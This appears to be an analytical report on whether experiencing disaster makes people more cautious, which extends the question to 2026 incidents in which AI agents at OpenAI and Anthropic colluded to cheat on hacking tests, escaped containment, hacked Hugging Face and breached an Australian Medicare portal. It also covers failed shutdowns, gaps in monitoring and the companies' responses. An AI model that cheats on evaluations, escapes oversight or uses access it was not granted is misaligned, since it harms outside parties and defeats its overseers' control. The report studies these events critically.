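The problem with shuffled managers is most serious for studies that estimate a separate effect for each manager, and less serious for those that test one recorded fact about hundreds of executives, such as disaster deaths in their birth counties. Bernile and colleagues did a similar shuffle by assigning birth counties at random, and found about as many false positives as expected. The studies of doctors and villagers avoid the problem because they recorded each person's own choices.

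Fee and colleagues' result is harder for Bernile and colleagues to explain. If childhood disasters affect how much companies borrow, a sudden change of executive should often change borrowing. One possible answer is that the new executive often has the same exposure type as the old one, as happened in about half of the changes in Bernile and colleagues' data.

### Who gets to the top

Even if executives influence their companies, the bold ones may have been bold before they experienced a catastrophe. In a model by the economists Goel and Thakor, managers compete for promotion and the board picks whoever gets the best result. Suppose nine of ten equally able managers run safe projects that earn about 10%, and the tenth takes a gamble with an even chance of earning 20% or nothing. The gamble has the same average return, but it raises that manager's chance of promotion from one in ten to one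 in two.

If every company had one such gambler, half of all chief executives would be gamblers, even though only a tenth of managers were. Researchers who studied these executives would find people who had taken a big risk, succeeded and stayed bold, and might conclude that success had made them bold. But success would not have changed the gamblers, and those who lost would never have become chief executives.

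Rau, Wu and Ieong (2025), in *Toxic Biases in CEO Selection*, looked for this kind of contest by studying exposure to pollution before birth, which people can't learn from. Some medical research links such exposure to impulsiveness in later life. They matched the birthplaces of 3,001 American-born chief executives with Superfund sites, polluted places that the US government has identified for possible clean-up. They classed 734 as exposed because at least one site was polluting their birth county in the year they were born. One is Mary Barra of General Motors, born in 1961 in a Michigan county with three such sites.

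Companies had more often promoted the exposed executives from within than hired them from outside. In the years before the promotion, these companies tied up more money in inventory and unpaid customer bills, and took seven or eight days longer than the typical 50 to turn spending back into cash. They also had lower sales per dollar of assets. Both measures improved after the promotion. Rau and colleagues suggest that the managers were taking risks inside the company and that boards mistook some of the results for skill.

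A company's debt ratio was about three percentage points higher under an executive born near one site than under an unexposed executive. The average ratio was 21%. Exposed executives also held less cash, bought more companies in unrelated industries and were more likely to lose their jobs. Their companies performed worse on average, but exposed executives were also more likely to lead one of *Fortune*'s most admired companies. We would expect both results if they were gambling. They were also more likely to have a private pilot's licence.

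Rau and colleagues have some good evidence that the pollution itself mattered. The results were stronger for chemicals known to harm development and weaker for exposure after birth, which a bad neighbourhood alone wouldn't explain. When an exposed executive died suddenly, most of the risky policies reversed over the next three years, compared with companies that lost an unexposed executive. That seems to conflict with Fee and colleagues' findings, although they looked for unusually large changes in any direction, while Rau and colleagues looked for changes in one direction. There were also too few sudden deaths to compare just the year before with the year after, because that comparison had more variables than observations.

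The evidence for the promotion contest is weaker. Rau and colleagues had no data on the managers who weren't promoted, and company accounts don't show which executive made a decision. The changes before promotion also fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People born near active sites made up a smaller share of chief executives than of all births, so exposure doesn't seem to have helped people become chief executives overall.

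That shortfall suggests another reason survivors could be bold even if the disaster taught them nothing. Suppose half the people in every county are bold. In a spared county, 40 bold people and 20 cautious ones become executives, so two-thirds of the executives are bold. In a stricken county of the same size, becoming an executive is harder, particularly for cautious people, and only 20 bold people and 5 cautious ones do. There, 80% of the executives are bold, although the disaster changed nobody's attitude to risk.

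Selection could explain some of the results on pollution, but it fits natural disasters less well. Executives were about as likely as other Americans to come from a county with a fatal disaster, so there is little sign that disasters kept people from the top. Bernile and colleagues also found that executives from the worst-hit counties were the most cautious, whereas selection should make them the boldest, because reaching the top would be hardest from there. Selection might therefore explain the boldness in their inverse-U pattern, but probably not the caution.

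Families can also differ before a disaster happens. Raghavendra Rau, who co-wrote the study of childhood disasters with Bernile, has since warned, with new colleagues, that risk-loving parents may have chosen to live in dangerous places. Richer parents may also have protected their children from the worst effects. Comparing neighbouring counties reduces the first problem but not the second.

Ambition may also affect who becomes a decision-maker. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned managers to several teams in a laboratory. Some managers consistently improved their teams' performance, but people who wanted to be in charge did worse than people picked at random. Although the experiment measured skill rather than caution, it is a reason to doubt that people who seek power resemble everyone else who lived through the same event.

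### Unpublished results and flexible measures

Some of the pattern may come from which results researchers publish. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur and colleagues) re-examined 110 recent articles from leading journals and found that published results cluster just past the threshold for statistical significance, which is strong evidence of publication bias. The cluster disappeared when other researchers reanalysed the data.

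Publication bias could have an unusual effect in research on survivors, making the published results look more extreme and contradictory while leaving the average roughly unchanged. Studies that find survivors either more cautious or bolder are interesting, but a study that finds no change is probably harder to publish. Baumann's collection fits this account, with an average close to zero and a very wide spread, but it would look the same if disasters really do affect groups differently. About a quarter of the results Baumann collected were also mixed or showed no effect, so journals do publish at least some such findings.

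Testing many outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. If military service had no effect, a study of eight unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 34% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95^8). The chance would be somewhat lower for Benmelech and Frydman's eight outcomes, because some, such as debt and investment, are related.

Brodeur and colleagues' results suggest that a study's findings can depend heavily on how it measures its outcome. When the teams changed some part of an analysis, 72% of the significant results stayed significant and in the same direction. When they changed the outcome measure, only 45% did, although that figure comes from 96 tests. This is worrying for research on executives because there is no standard measure of how cautious a company is.

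This doesn't justify dismissing the whole field. The typical effect in the reanalyses was almost the same size as in the original articles, and 87% of significant results held up when the teams added new data. But those articles appeared in journals that require researchers to share their data, so other research may be less reliable. Some questions also leave researchers less choice about what to measure. A researcher who wants to know whether doctors avoid warfarin after a patient bleeds will naturally count warfarin prescriptions.

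### Does caution carry over to other dangers?

People who have lived through a danger often become more worried about it. *Media Exposure, Disaster Experience, and Risk Perception of Rural Households* cites research in which people who had experienced landslides thought disasters more likely, and people who had experienced floods saw more risk of flooding and wanted more insurance. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* reports that on the US Gulf Coast, each additional bad experience of a tropical cyclone, such as an injury or damage to the home, was associated with a 3.8% increase in the risk people thought cyclones posed to them personally. But it was not reliably associated with their view of future cyclone risk, so experience may raise only some kinds of worry, even about the same hazard.

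The evidence is much less consistent when the disaster people experienced differs from the kind of risk they later face. Earthquakes and floods had almost no average effect on how people gambled with money, and executives who lived through disasters as children borrowed more in some cases and less in others. Caution may not carry over to other kinds of risk, but the studies also differ in timing, so it may instead have faded. Studies with matching hazards often measure reactions within a few years, while the executives were making decisions decades after their childhoods.

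A few studies avoid this problem by testing the same people, at about the same time, on both the hazard they experienced and a different one. The doctors in Ontario became warier of warfarin but not of ACE inhibitors, and people from Hubei became warier of infection but not of gambling. In both cases the caution seems to have been limited to the original hazard.

The most important evidence on the other side is that companies run by executives who grew up amid severe disasters have lower injury rates. A tornado has little in common with a factory accident, so these executives seem to have carried something over from one kind of danger to another. Qiu, Magnan and Wang suggest it was concern for other people. If so, direct experience could make leaders more protective of people in general, even when they learn nothing useful about the next hazard. But one study of companies' injury records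 is weak support for such a broad claim, and the executives may have had unusual families or employers.

The villagers in Java, who gambled less after floods and earthquakes, may be only a partial exception. If they were cautious with money because they expected another disaster, that caution would fade once they felt safe.

### Which research designs isolate the experience best?

Nobody can randomly assign people to catastrophes. The near-miss experiments did use random assignment, which makes them good evidence of cause and effect, but the participants mostly read about the events. Among studies of direct experience, the designs rank roughly like this, from strongest to weakest:

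1. Comparing the same people before and after an event they did not choose, alongside people it affected less. The surveys around the Japanese earthquake and the Vietnamese typhoon did this. The study of warfarin comes close, with other drugs as its comparison. A person's upbringing and lasting character can't explain a change between two dates, but lost income or new rules could.

2. Following a company before and after one of its directors goes through a bankruptcy elsewhere. The company keeps the same director, and its own troubles didn't cause the event. This design ranks lower because researchers see only what the company did and have to guess how much the director had to do with it.

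3. Comparing people whom chance exposed to different things, without a measurement from before the event. Examples are stricken and spared villages in Java, neighbouring American counties, and men born just early or late enough to face a different draft. The comparison works only if the groups were alike to begin with, which researchers can check only in part.

4. Comparing a company with itself under different executives. This removes lasting differences between companies, but the board may have chosen the new executive because it wanted a change. A sudden death makes the timing accidental, though the board still picks the successor. Bernile and colleagues' work is stronger than most research on executives because they used this design and also compared neighbouring counties.

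5. Comparing different companies or countries and adjusting for their known differences. Much of the evidence on military executives, environmental ratings and heads of state is of this kind. Anything the researchers failed to measure could explain the result. Studies that estimate a separate effect for each manager also belong here, unless the real managers clearly outperform shuffled ones.

6. Reconstructing the history of a single leader, as Cohen did with Khrushchev and Musharraf. Private records can reveal what a leader feared and when, which company accounts never could. But there is no second Khrushchev who missed the Cuban crisis, so we can't tell whether he would have grown more careful anyway.

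## Have AI incidents made AI companies and governments more cautious?

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had entered computer systems without permission. Many of these agents used frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, including some the companies had not yet released. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so the incidents were closer to near misses than to catastrophes. But they happened to the people who build the technology, and those people's reactions are unusually well documented.

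### The first escapes and the August pause

In May, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could hack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the models colluded to cheat on the tests and eventually got out onto the internet. Staff took weeks to notice. They cleaned up the affected system, but two days later the models escaped again, unnoticed. OpenAI shut them down only in July, after they had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

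Staff treated the first escape, which was a near miss, as a fault to repair. They stopped only after an outsider was harmed. Similarly, people in the near-miss experiments rated a manager lower for a failure but not for a near miss.

After the hack, OpenAI did much more. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, using rewards) on the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, smaller training runs had resumed, but its largest planned run and much of the work on Astra, its next major model, were still on hold. Work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune (2026).

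OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, to all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on its more capable models. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) puts this at a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high because the monitoring doesn't cover everything a cluster does. Still, the monitoring continually uses computing power, which makes it better evidence of caution than a statement of concern.

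Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The pause followed two incidents, one of them during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The dates suggest that some training had already stopped when Anthropic made its first statement. The two statements may have been about different models, but anyone who relied on the first would have thought the company less careful than it was.

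### The September pause and the new rules

On 20 September another OpenAI model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

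OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned to start a fresh run instead.

After the first escape, earlier in the year, OpenAI's staff cleaned up and carried on, but after a similar escape in September the company halted its most advanced work and abandoned a training run. This contrast is the best evidence in this record that experience changed how OpenAI behaved. Detection time also fell from weeks to 15 minutes, though that reflects improved skill more than caution. However, OpenAI had other reasons to react strongly in September, because its models had become more capable and another scandal would have done it more harm.

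On 28 September, OpenAI then wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", meaning that its documents did not yet meet that standard. In October it announced that frontier models would have no internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

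OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings together the rules for research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. These reviews affect deployment decisions (whether to release a model, widen its use, hold it back or withdraw it). During research, OpenAI can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and work halts automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Stopping within 35 seconds would be a great improvement on two and a half hours if the mechanism works when it is needed, but the earlier automatic shutdown did not work.

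### Old incidents and late warnings

OpenAI also began publishing reports of its agents' misbehaviour. The first six under a new disclosure framework appeared in mid-September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the four cases it added that day "critical", but had taken months to find or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of the cases date from before the August changes, so the growing list reflects how little OpenAI had been monitoring its agents before then and isn't evidence that the changes failed.

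The best-documented case is in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

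OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, another 29 days later. It emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. News of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

So OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach when it published its August account of stricter safeguards, but it had not told Australia. It sent the email on 9 September, California time. The same day, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for a law requiring companies to give affected parties "prompt written notice" of such breaches. OpenAI had become more careful about containing its models before it did so about warning the people they had harmed.

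### Were the incidents the reason?

OpenAI said it slowed Astra in August because of the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. That level depends on what a model can do, so OpenAI might have slowed Astra even if no agent had ever escaped. The two developments came within weeks of each other, so we can't separate their effects. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the slowdown was the first public case of a leading company slowing a model over cybersecurity.

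Lehane's policy statement raises the same problem. OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane attributes the change to "the recent jump in capabilities", not to the incidents.

The companies also faced pressures that had little to do with fear of their own technology. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the US Senate was investigating the Hugging Face hack. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause in training. The companies' announcements would probably have read much the same whether their leaders stopped training out of alarm or to reassure investors, senators and employees.

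Some legal pressure worked against caution. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing a call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development. Competitors who agree to slow down risk being accused of restricting the market.

In February 2026, before these incidents, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November cited that decision in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Anthropic still paused in the summer, though it was no longer committed to doing so, so the incidents may have changed its mind. But Nolan reports that it had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before it reported the incidents that led to the pause. At least some of its extra caution must have had another cause.

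Comparing AI companies that had incidents with one that had none would help to settle the question, but Axios reports that every major AI company disclosed cyber incidents at around this time. Even a company without incidents would be an imperfect comparison, because it would have known about the others' incidents, faced the same politicians and competed for the same staff.

Companies also kept releasing models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and continued preparing the model for release. By mid-November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked an updated Astra among the top models, and Google DeepMind had just released its fourth model in seven weeks.

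OpenAI's caution therefore looks fairly specific. It became much stricter about what models could access during training, when the accidents happened, just as the Ontario doctors became warier of warfarin but not of other drugs. There is less evidence that the incidents made it reluctant to build or sell more powerful models.

### Australia and the European Union

The Australian government reacted quickly to the OpenAI breach, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was already campaigning for AI safeguards. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the breach as strengthening that campaign. In September the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its own agencies. On 10 November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and "significant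 penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

The review made 18 recommendations, and the Australian government accepted them all. One asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This is weaker than the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), which presents compulsory reporting as settled. The government did not release the review's findings, so it is hard to judge whether the measures address what went wrong. New laws are due to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), so Australia's more cautious approach is still mostly at the planning stage.

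The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before the incidents. From 2 August 2026, the Act gave the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research.

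Australia's own systems had been breached, while the Commission was, as far as anyone has reported, reacting to breaches elsewhere. Yet the Commission was closer to using legal powers against the companies. This compares only two governments, and the Commission already had a law it could use. But it suggests that a government may not need direct experience to act if it already has the authority and staff.

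### The debate about warning shots

In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is a visible failure that falls short of a catastrophe. People disagree about whether companies and governments would respond to one by becoming more cautious, explaining it away, or racing to develop AI even faster.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that AI incidents have made some people in the industry more cautious. Nolan reports that the incidents prompted more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign it. They asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. When the training pauses followed, Roon, a commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether they were a "success story" for the letter.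 Roon wanted the next pause to come "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events."

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were "a good first step" but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." He thought serious preventive controls were still missing. Axios wrote in August that neither of the two companies was stopping.

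Political reactions also support the doubters. In November Amodei proposed a law that would, among other things, make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies using regulation to protect themselves from competitors. If officials see an AI company's warning as a business strategy, the company's next accident may not persuade them either.

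An explanation can also make an incident seem smaller without being false. Axios reported that Anthropic's models did not technically escape their test environment, because somebody had accidentally given them internet access. Redwood Research, an outside group that studied the OpenAI agents, concluded that the agents were trying to get a high score and had no longer-term scheme. Both findings may well be right, and both are somewhat reassuring. But a model that will break into a stranger's computer for a better score is still dangerous. Cutting off internet access during training doesn't remove that tendency, so the model could still act on it if it has internet access after release.

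OpenAI's own arguments give some basis for the fear of a faster race. After the Hugging Face hack, Pachocki spoke of the need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the company's own incidents to argue for stronger standards across the industry. It also argues that defenders have only a brief advantage over attackers and should get advanced AI while it lasts. On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Safety* newsroom). There is a sensible case for the launch, because attackers will eventually have similar models whatever OpenAI does. But evidence of AI's hacking ability became part of the argument for releasing a more capable hacking model.

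Competition makes it harder for a company to act alone on a warning. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back can fall behind. OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which every developer would have to prove that its safeguards work before continuing. A shared rule would make caution depend less on which company had the most recent accident, but the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it.

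The limited harm the agents did offers little reassurance. OpenAI's containment failed repeatedly in the Hugging Face case, and in September a person had to step in after the automatic shutdown failed. The damage stayed small partly because the agents were pursuing test scores and answers, which they could get without destroying anything. An agent with a different goal could have done much more damage with the same access.

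Perhaps only a deadly incident would change more. One case from 2026 bears on this, though it didn't involve a rogue agent. In April Altman apologised to the community of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because OpenAI had not alerted the police to a user its systems had flagged. That user later carried out Canada's deadliest school shooting in nearly four decades. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI lowered its threshold for reporting users and set up contact with the Canadian police. These changes addressed the specific failure and were voluntary, since Canada still had no law requiring AI companies to report such threats.

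## Should experience of catastrophe count when choosing who decides on frontier AI and on escalation?

On 27 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity by its agents to one of the company's hacking tests. They advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Someone who had lived through a disaster might have stopped it. Whether companies and governments should seek out people with that experience depends on who now has the power to stop risky activity, and on whether another approach would work better.

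### Who decides whether to release a model?

At OpenAI, managers make most of these decisions. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects their advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result.

The committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can also halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI accepted this in October 2025 so that Delaware would not object to its restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, later testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that nobody had resisted.

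When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, Kolter served on it with a technology executive, a former general counsel of Sony and Paul Nakasone, a retired army general who once led US Cyber Command. Nakasone was still a member in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who has evaluated frontier models for the US government and founded a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests.

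Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose trustees hold no shares in the company, elects most of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned share sale, gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can block company decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy.

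Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his managers decide on releases, and the directors supervise them. The Trust could replace most of those directors if it disliked a decision, but the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Before the share sale, Amodei could also break a tied vote on the seven-member board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). One seat was empty in early October, so the six remaining directors could have tied.

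In October 2026 the Trust had four members and a vacancy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists them as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Stubbs, who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence. The board's own safety and risk committee had two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They were Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. In Narasimhan's industry, a bad product can kill and regulators decide what goes on sale.

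Bernanke's appointment shows that experience of a catastrophe already counts in choosing trustees. When Anthropic announced the appointment, Shah praised him for having "guided the country through the worst financial crisis in nearly a century" and called that the standard for trustees. Bernanke is due to help with research on how AI affects the economy, and his experience of a financial crisis is relevant to that work. The studies of executives and doctors give little reason to think this experience would also help him judge whether an AI agent can escape from a test. His record also can't show what living through a crisis adds to studying one, because he had spent decades researching the Great Depression before 2008.

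Governments have less say over model releases than companies do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking the law, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 demands little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. Federal testing before release was still voluntary in June 2026, when OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed making it compulsory. The European Commission can restrict the sale of a model, which gives it more formal power over releases than any US federal agency had then.

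### Who decides whether to escalate?

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Officers check that the order is genuine and should refuse an illegal one, but they have no right to block a legal order they think is unwise.

The newer rules concern the role of machines in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. Congress wrote a similar principle into a defence law in December 2024. A month earlier, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in a joint statement that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but there is no means of checking whether either side keeps to the agreement.

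For other weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces can use them. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

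These rules address whether a human decides, but not who that human should be. Voters can choose a president with any past. US law even counts recent military experience against candidates for defence secretary, since a newly retired officer can't take the post without a waiver from Congress. The rule is meant to protect civilian control of the armed forces, which seems sensible given how often combat veterans started disputes in countries without such control.

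### The case for weighing experience

One reason to want survivors in these jobs is that they know how safeguards fail in practice. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors it had for reading its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Someone who had been through an accident might have asked whether the monitors were running as well as whether they existed. However, the surgeons who learned from a death were colleagues of the one who had operated, so an accident investigator who has studied fifty failures may be more useful than someone who was present at one.

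Survivors may also be more willing to stop. Stopping costs money immediately, while the harm it prevents may never be visible, so it's easy to put off. The Ontario doctors held back after a patient bled, and the executives from hard-hit counties may have made their workplaces safer.

Experience of catastrophe can also give decision-makers credibility. When Amodei proposed limits on AI development, a presidential adviser dismissed them as a way to hold back competitors. It would be harder to say that about a proposal from a retired general or a former crash investigator with no shares in Amodei's company. But credibility also helps bold leaders, and a combat veteran who wants a war can probably win support for it more easily than a civilian can.

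### The case against

A career history can show that someone went through a disaster but not what they learned from it. A selection panel could easily pick a survivor who had concluded that disasters are survivable, as the directors seem to have done after experiencing a bankruptcy that cost little.

People may also become cautious only about the hazard they experienced, as the Ontario doctors did. This is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons, because some leaders have been through a nuclear crisis but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. The people who come closest are the staff who dealt with the escapes of 2026, and a rule that favoured them would favour whichever company had the most accidents. They have also mostly experienced near misses, which can convince people that the safeguards work.

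More caution isn't always better. Doctors who avoided warfarin after a patient bled probably left some patients to have strokes that the drug would have prevented. A company that holds back a model could delay a medical treatment or leave software flaws for attackers to find first. In a military crisis, a leader too frightened to respond may invite an attack. Fear can also lead to escalation, as when Mao put his missile forces on full alert because he feared a Soviet strike. So a panel that wants a safer decision-maker can't just choose the most frightened candidate.

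Finally, screening candidates by trauma is unfair. A panel would have to ask them about deaths or violence they might not want to discuss. American law generally forbids employers to ask about disabilities before offering a job, and post-traumatic stress disorder can count as one. A preference for combat experience would also favour men, since the US armed forces did not open all combat jobs to women until 2016. The federal government does give veterans an advantage in hiring, but it does so to reward their service, not because of how war changes people.

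### How much could selection achieve?

We can work out how far a preference for experienced candidates would help if experience really does make people more cautious. Suppose caution follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and experience raises the average by d standard deviations. Now pick one experienced and one inexperienced candidate at random. The difference between their scores averages d, and its variance is 2, because each person contributes a variance of 1. The chance that the experienced candidate is the more cautious of the two is therefore:

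Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Shift towards caution (d) | Chance that the experienced candidate is the more cautious | Share of experienced candidates as reckless as the boldest 5% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.043 | 51% | 4.6% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1.6% |

The 0.043 is the main average from Baumann's review of disasters, wars and crises. With an effect that small, choosing the survivor is hardly better than tossing a coin. A shift of 0.2 is close to Baumann's average for economic shocks, and 0.5 is far more than the average for any type of event in the review. Most of the studies in the review measured gambles with money, so the figure for safety could be quite different.

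The last column gives the idea more support. With a shift of 0.2, the share of very reckless candidates falls by about a third, which could matter a lot in a job where one reckless person can do enormous damage. But this assumes that experience moves everyone by the same amount. If it makes some people bolder and others more careful, it also widens the spread. With the same average shift and a spread 20% wider, the experienced candidates would still be more cautious on average, but 6.2% of them would be as reckless as the boldest 5% of the others.

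The effect also varies around this average from event to event. Across the range of results that Baumann thought plausible for a new study, the experienced candidate would be the more cautious in anywhere from 35% to 69% of pairs. A panel would rarely know where in that range its candidate fell.

Requiring decision-makers to have lived through a catastrophe would mean choosing considerably less skilled people. If two of 40 qualified candidates have lived through one, and skill follows a bell curve, the best of the 40 will typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above average in skill, and the better of the two survivors only about 0.6. Choosing the survivor would give up about 1.6 standard deviations of skill to gain perhaps 0.2 of caution. Using experience only to choose between equally good candidates avoids that loss.

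Measuring caution directly might work better, even with a poor measure. If the panel scores five candidates on a test that correlates at only 0.3 with how carefully they would act in the job, the top scorer will be on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on the test. The expected gain in real caution is then 0.3 × 1.16, or about 0.35 standard deviations, which is more than the gain from preferring survivors at d = 0.2. Past decisions would probably be the best thing to score, such as whether a candidate has ever delayed a launch under pressure and what happened next. Nobody has shown that such a score predicts decisions about frontier AI, but it is evidence about the individual candidate rather than a group they belong to.

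Experience of catastrophe therefore deserves some weight when it involved the kind of hazard the candidate would be deciding on and the candidate can point to something they did differently afterwards, but it would be a poor requirement for the role.

### Wargames and exercises

If people learn something useful from living through a disaster, they might learn part of it from a simulation, without the deaths. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 Cold War games in which American officials and officers played through international crises. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none.

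The players' restraint in the games is encouraging, because none of them had been through a nuclear war. But Pauly's records don't show that the games made them restrained, because there is no comparison group of similar officials who didn't play. Players also know that nobody will die, which could make them bolder than they would be in a real crisis, or more willing to follow their principles when doing so risks nothing.

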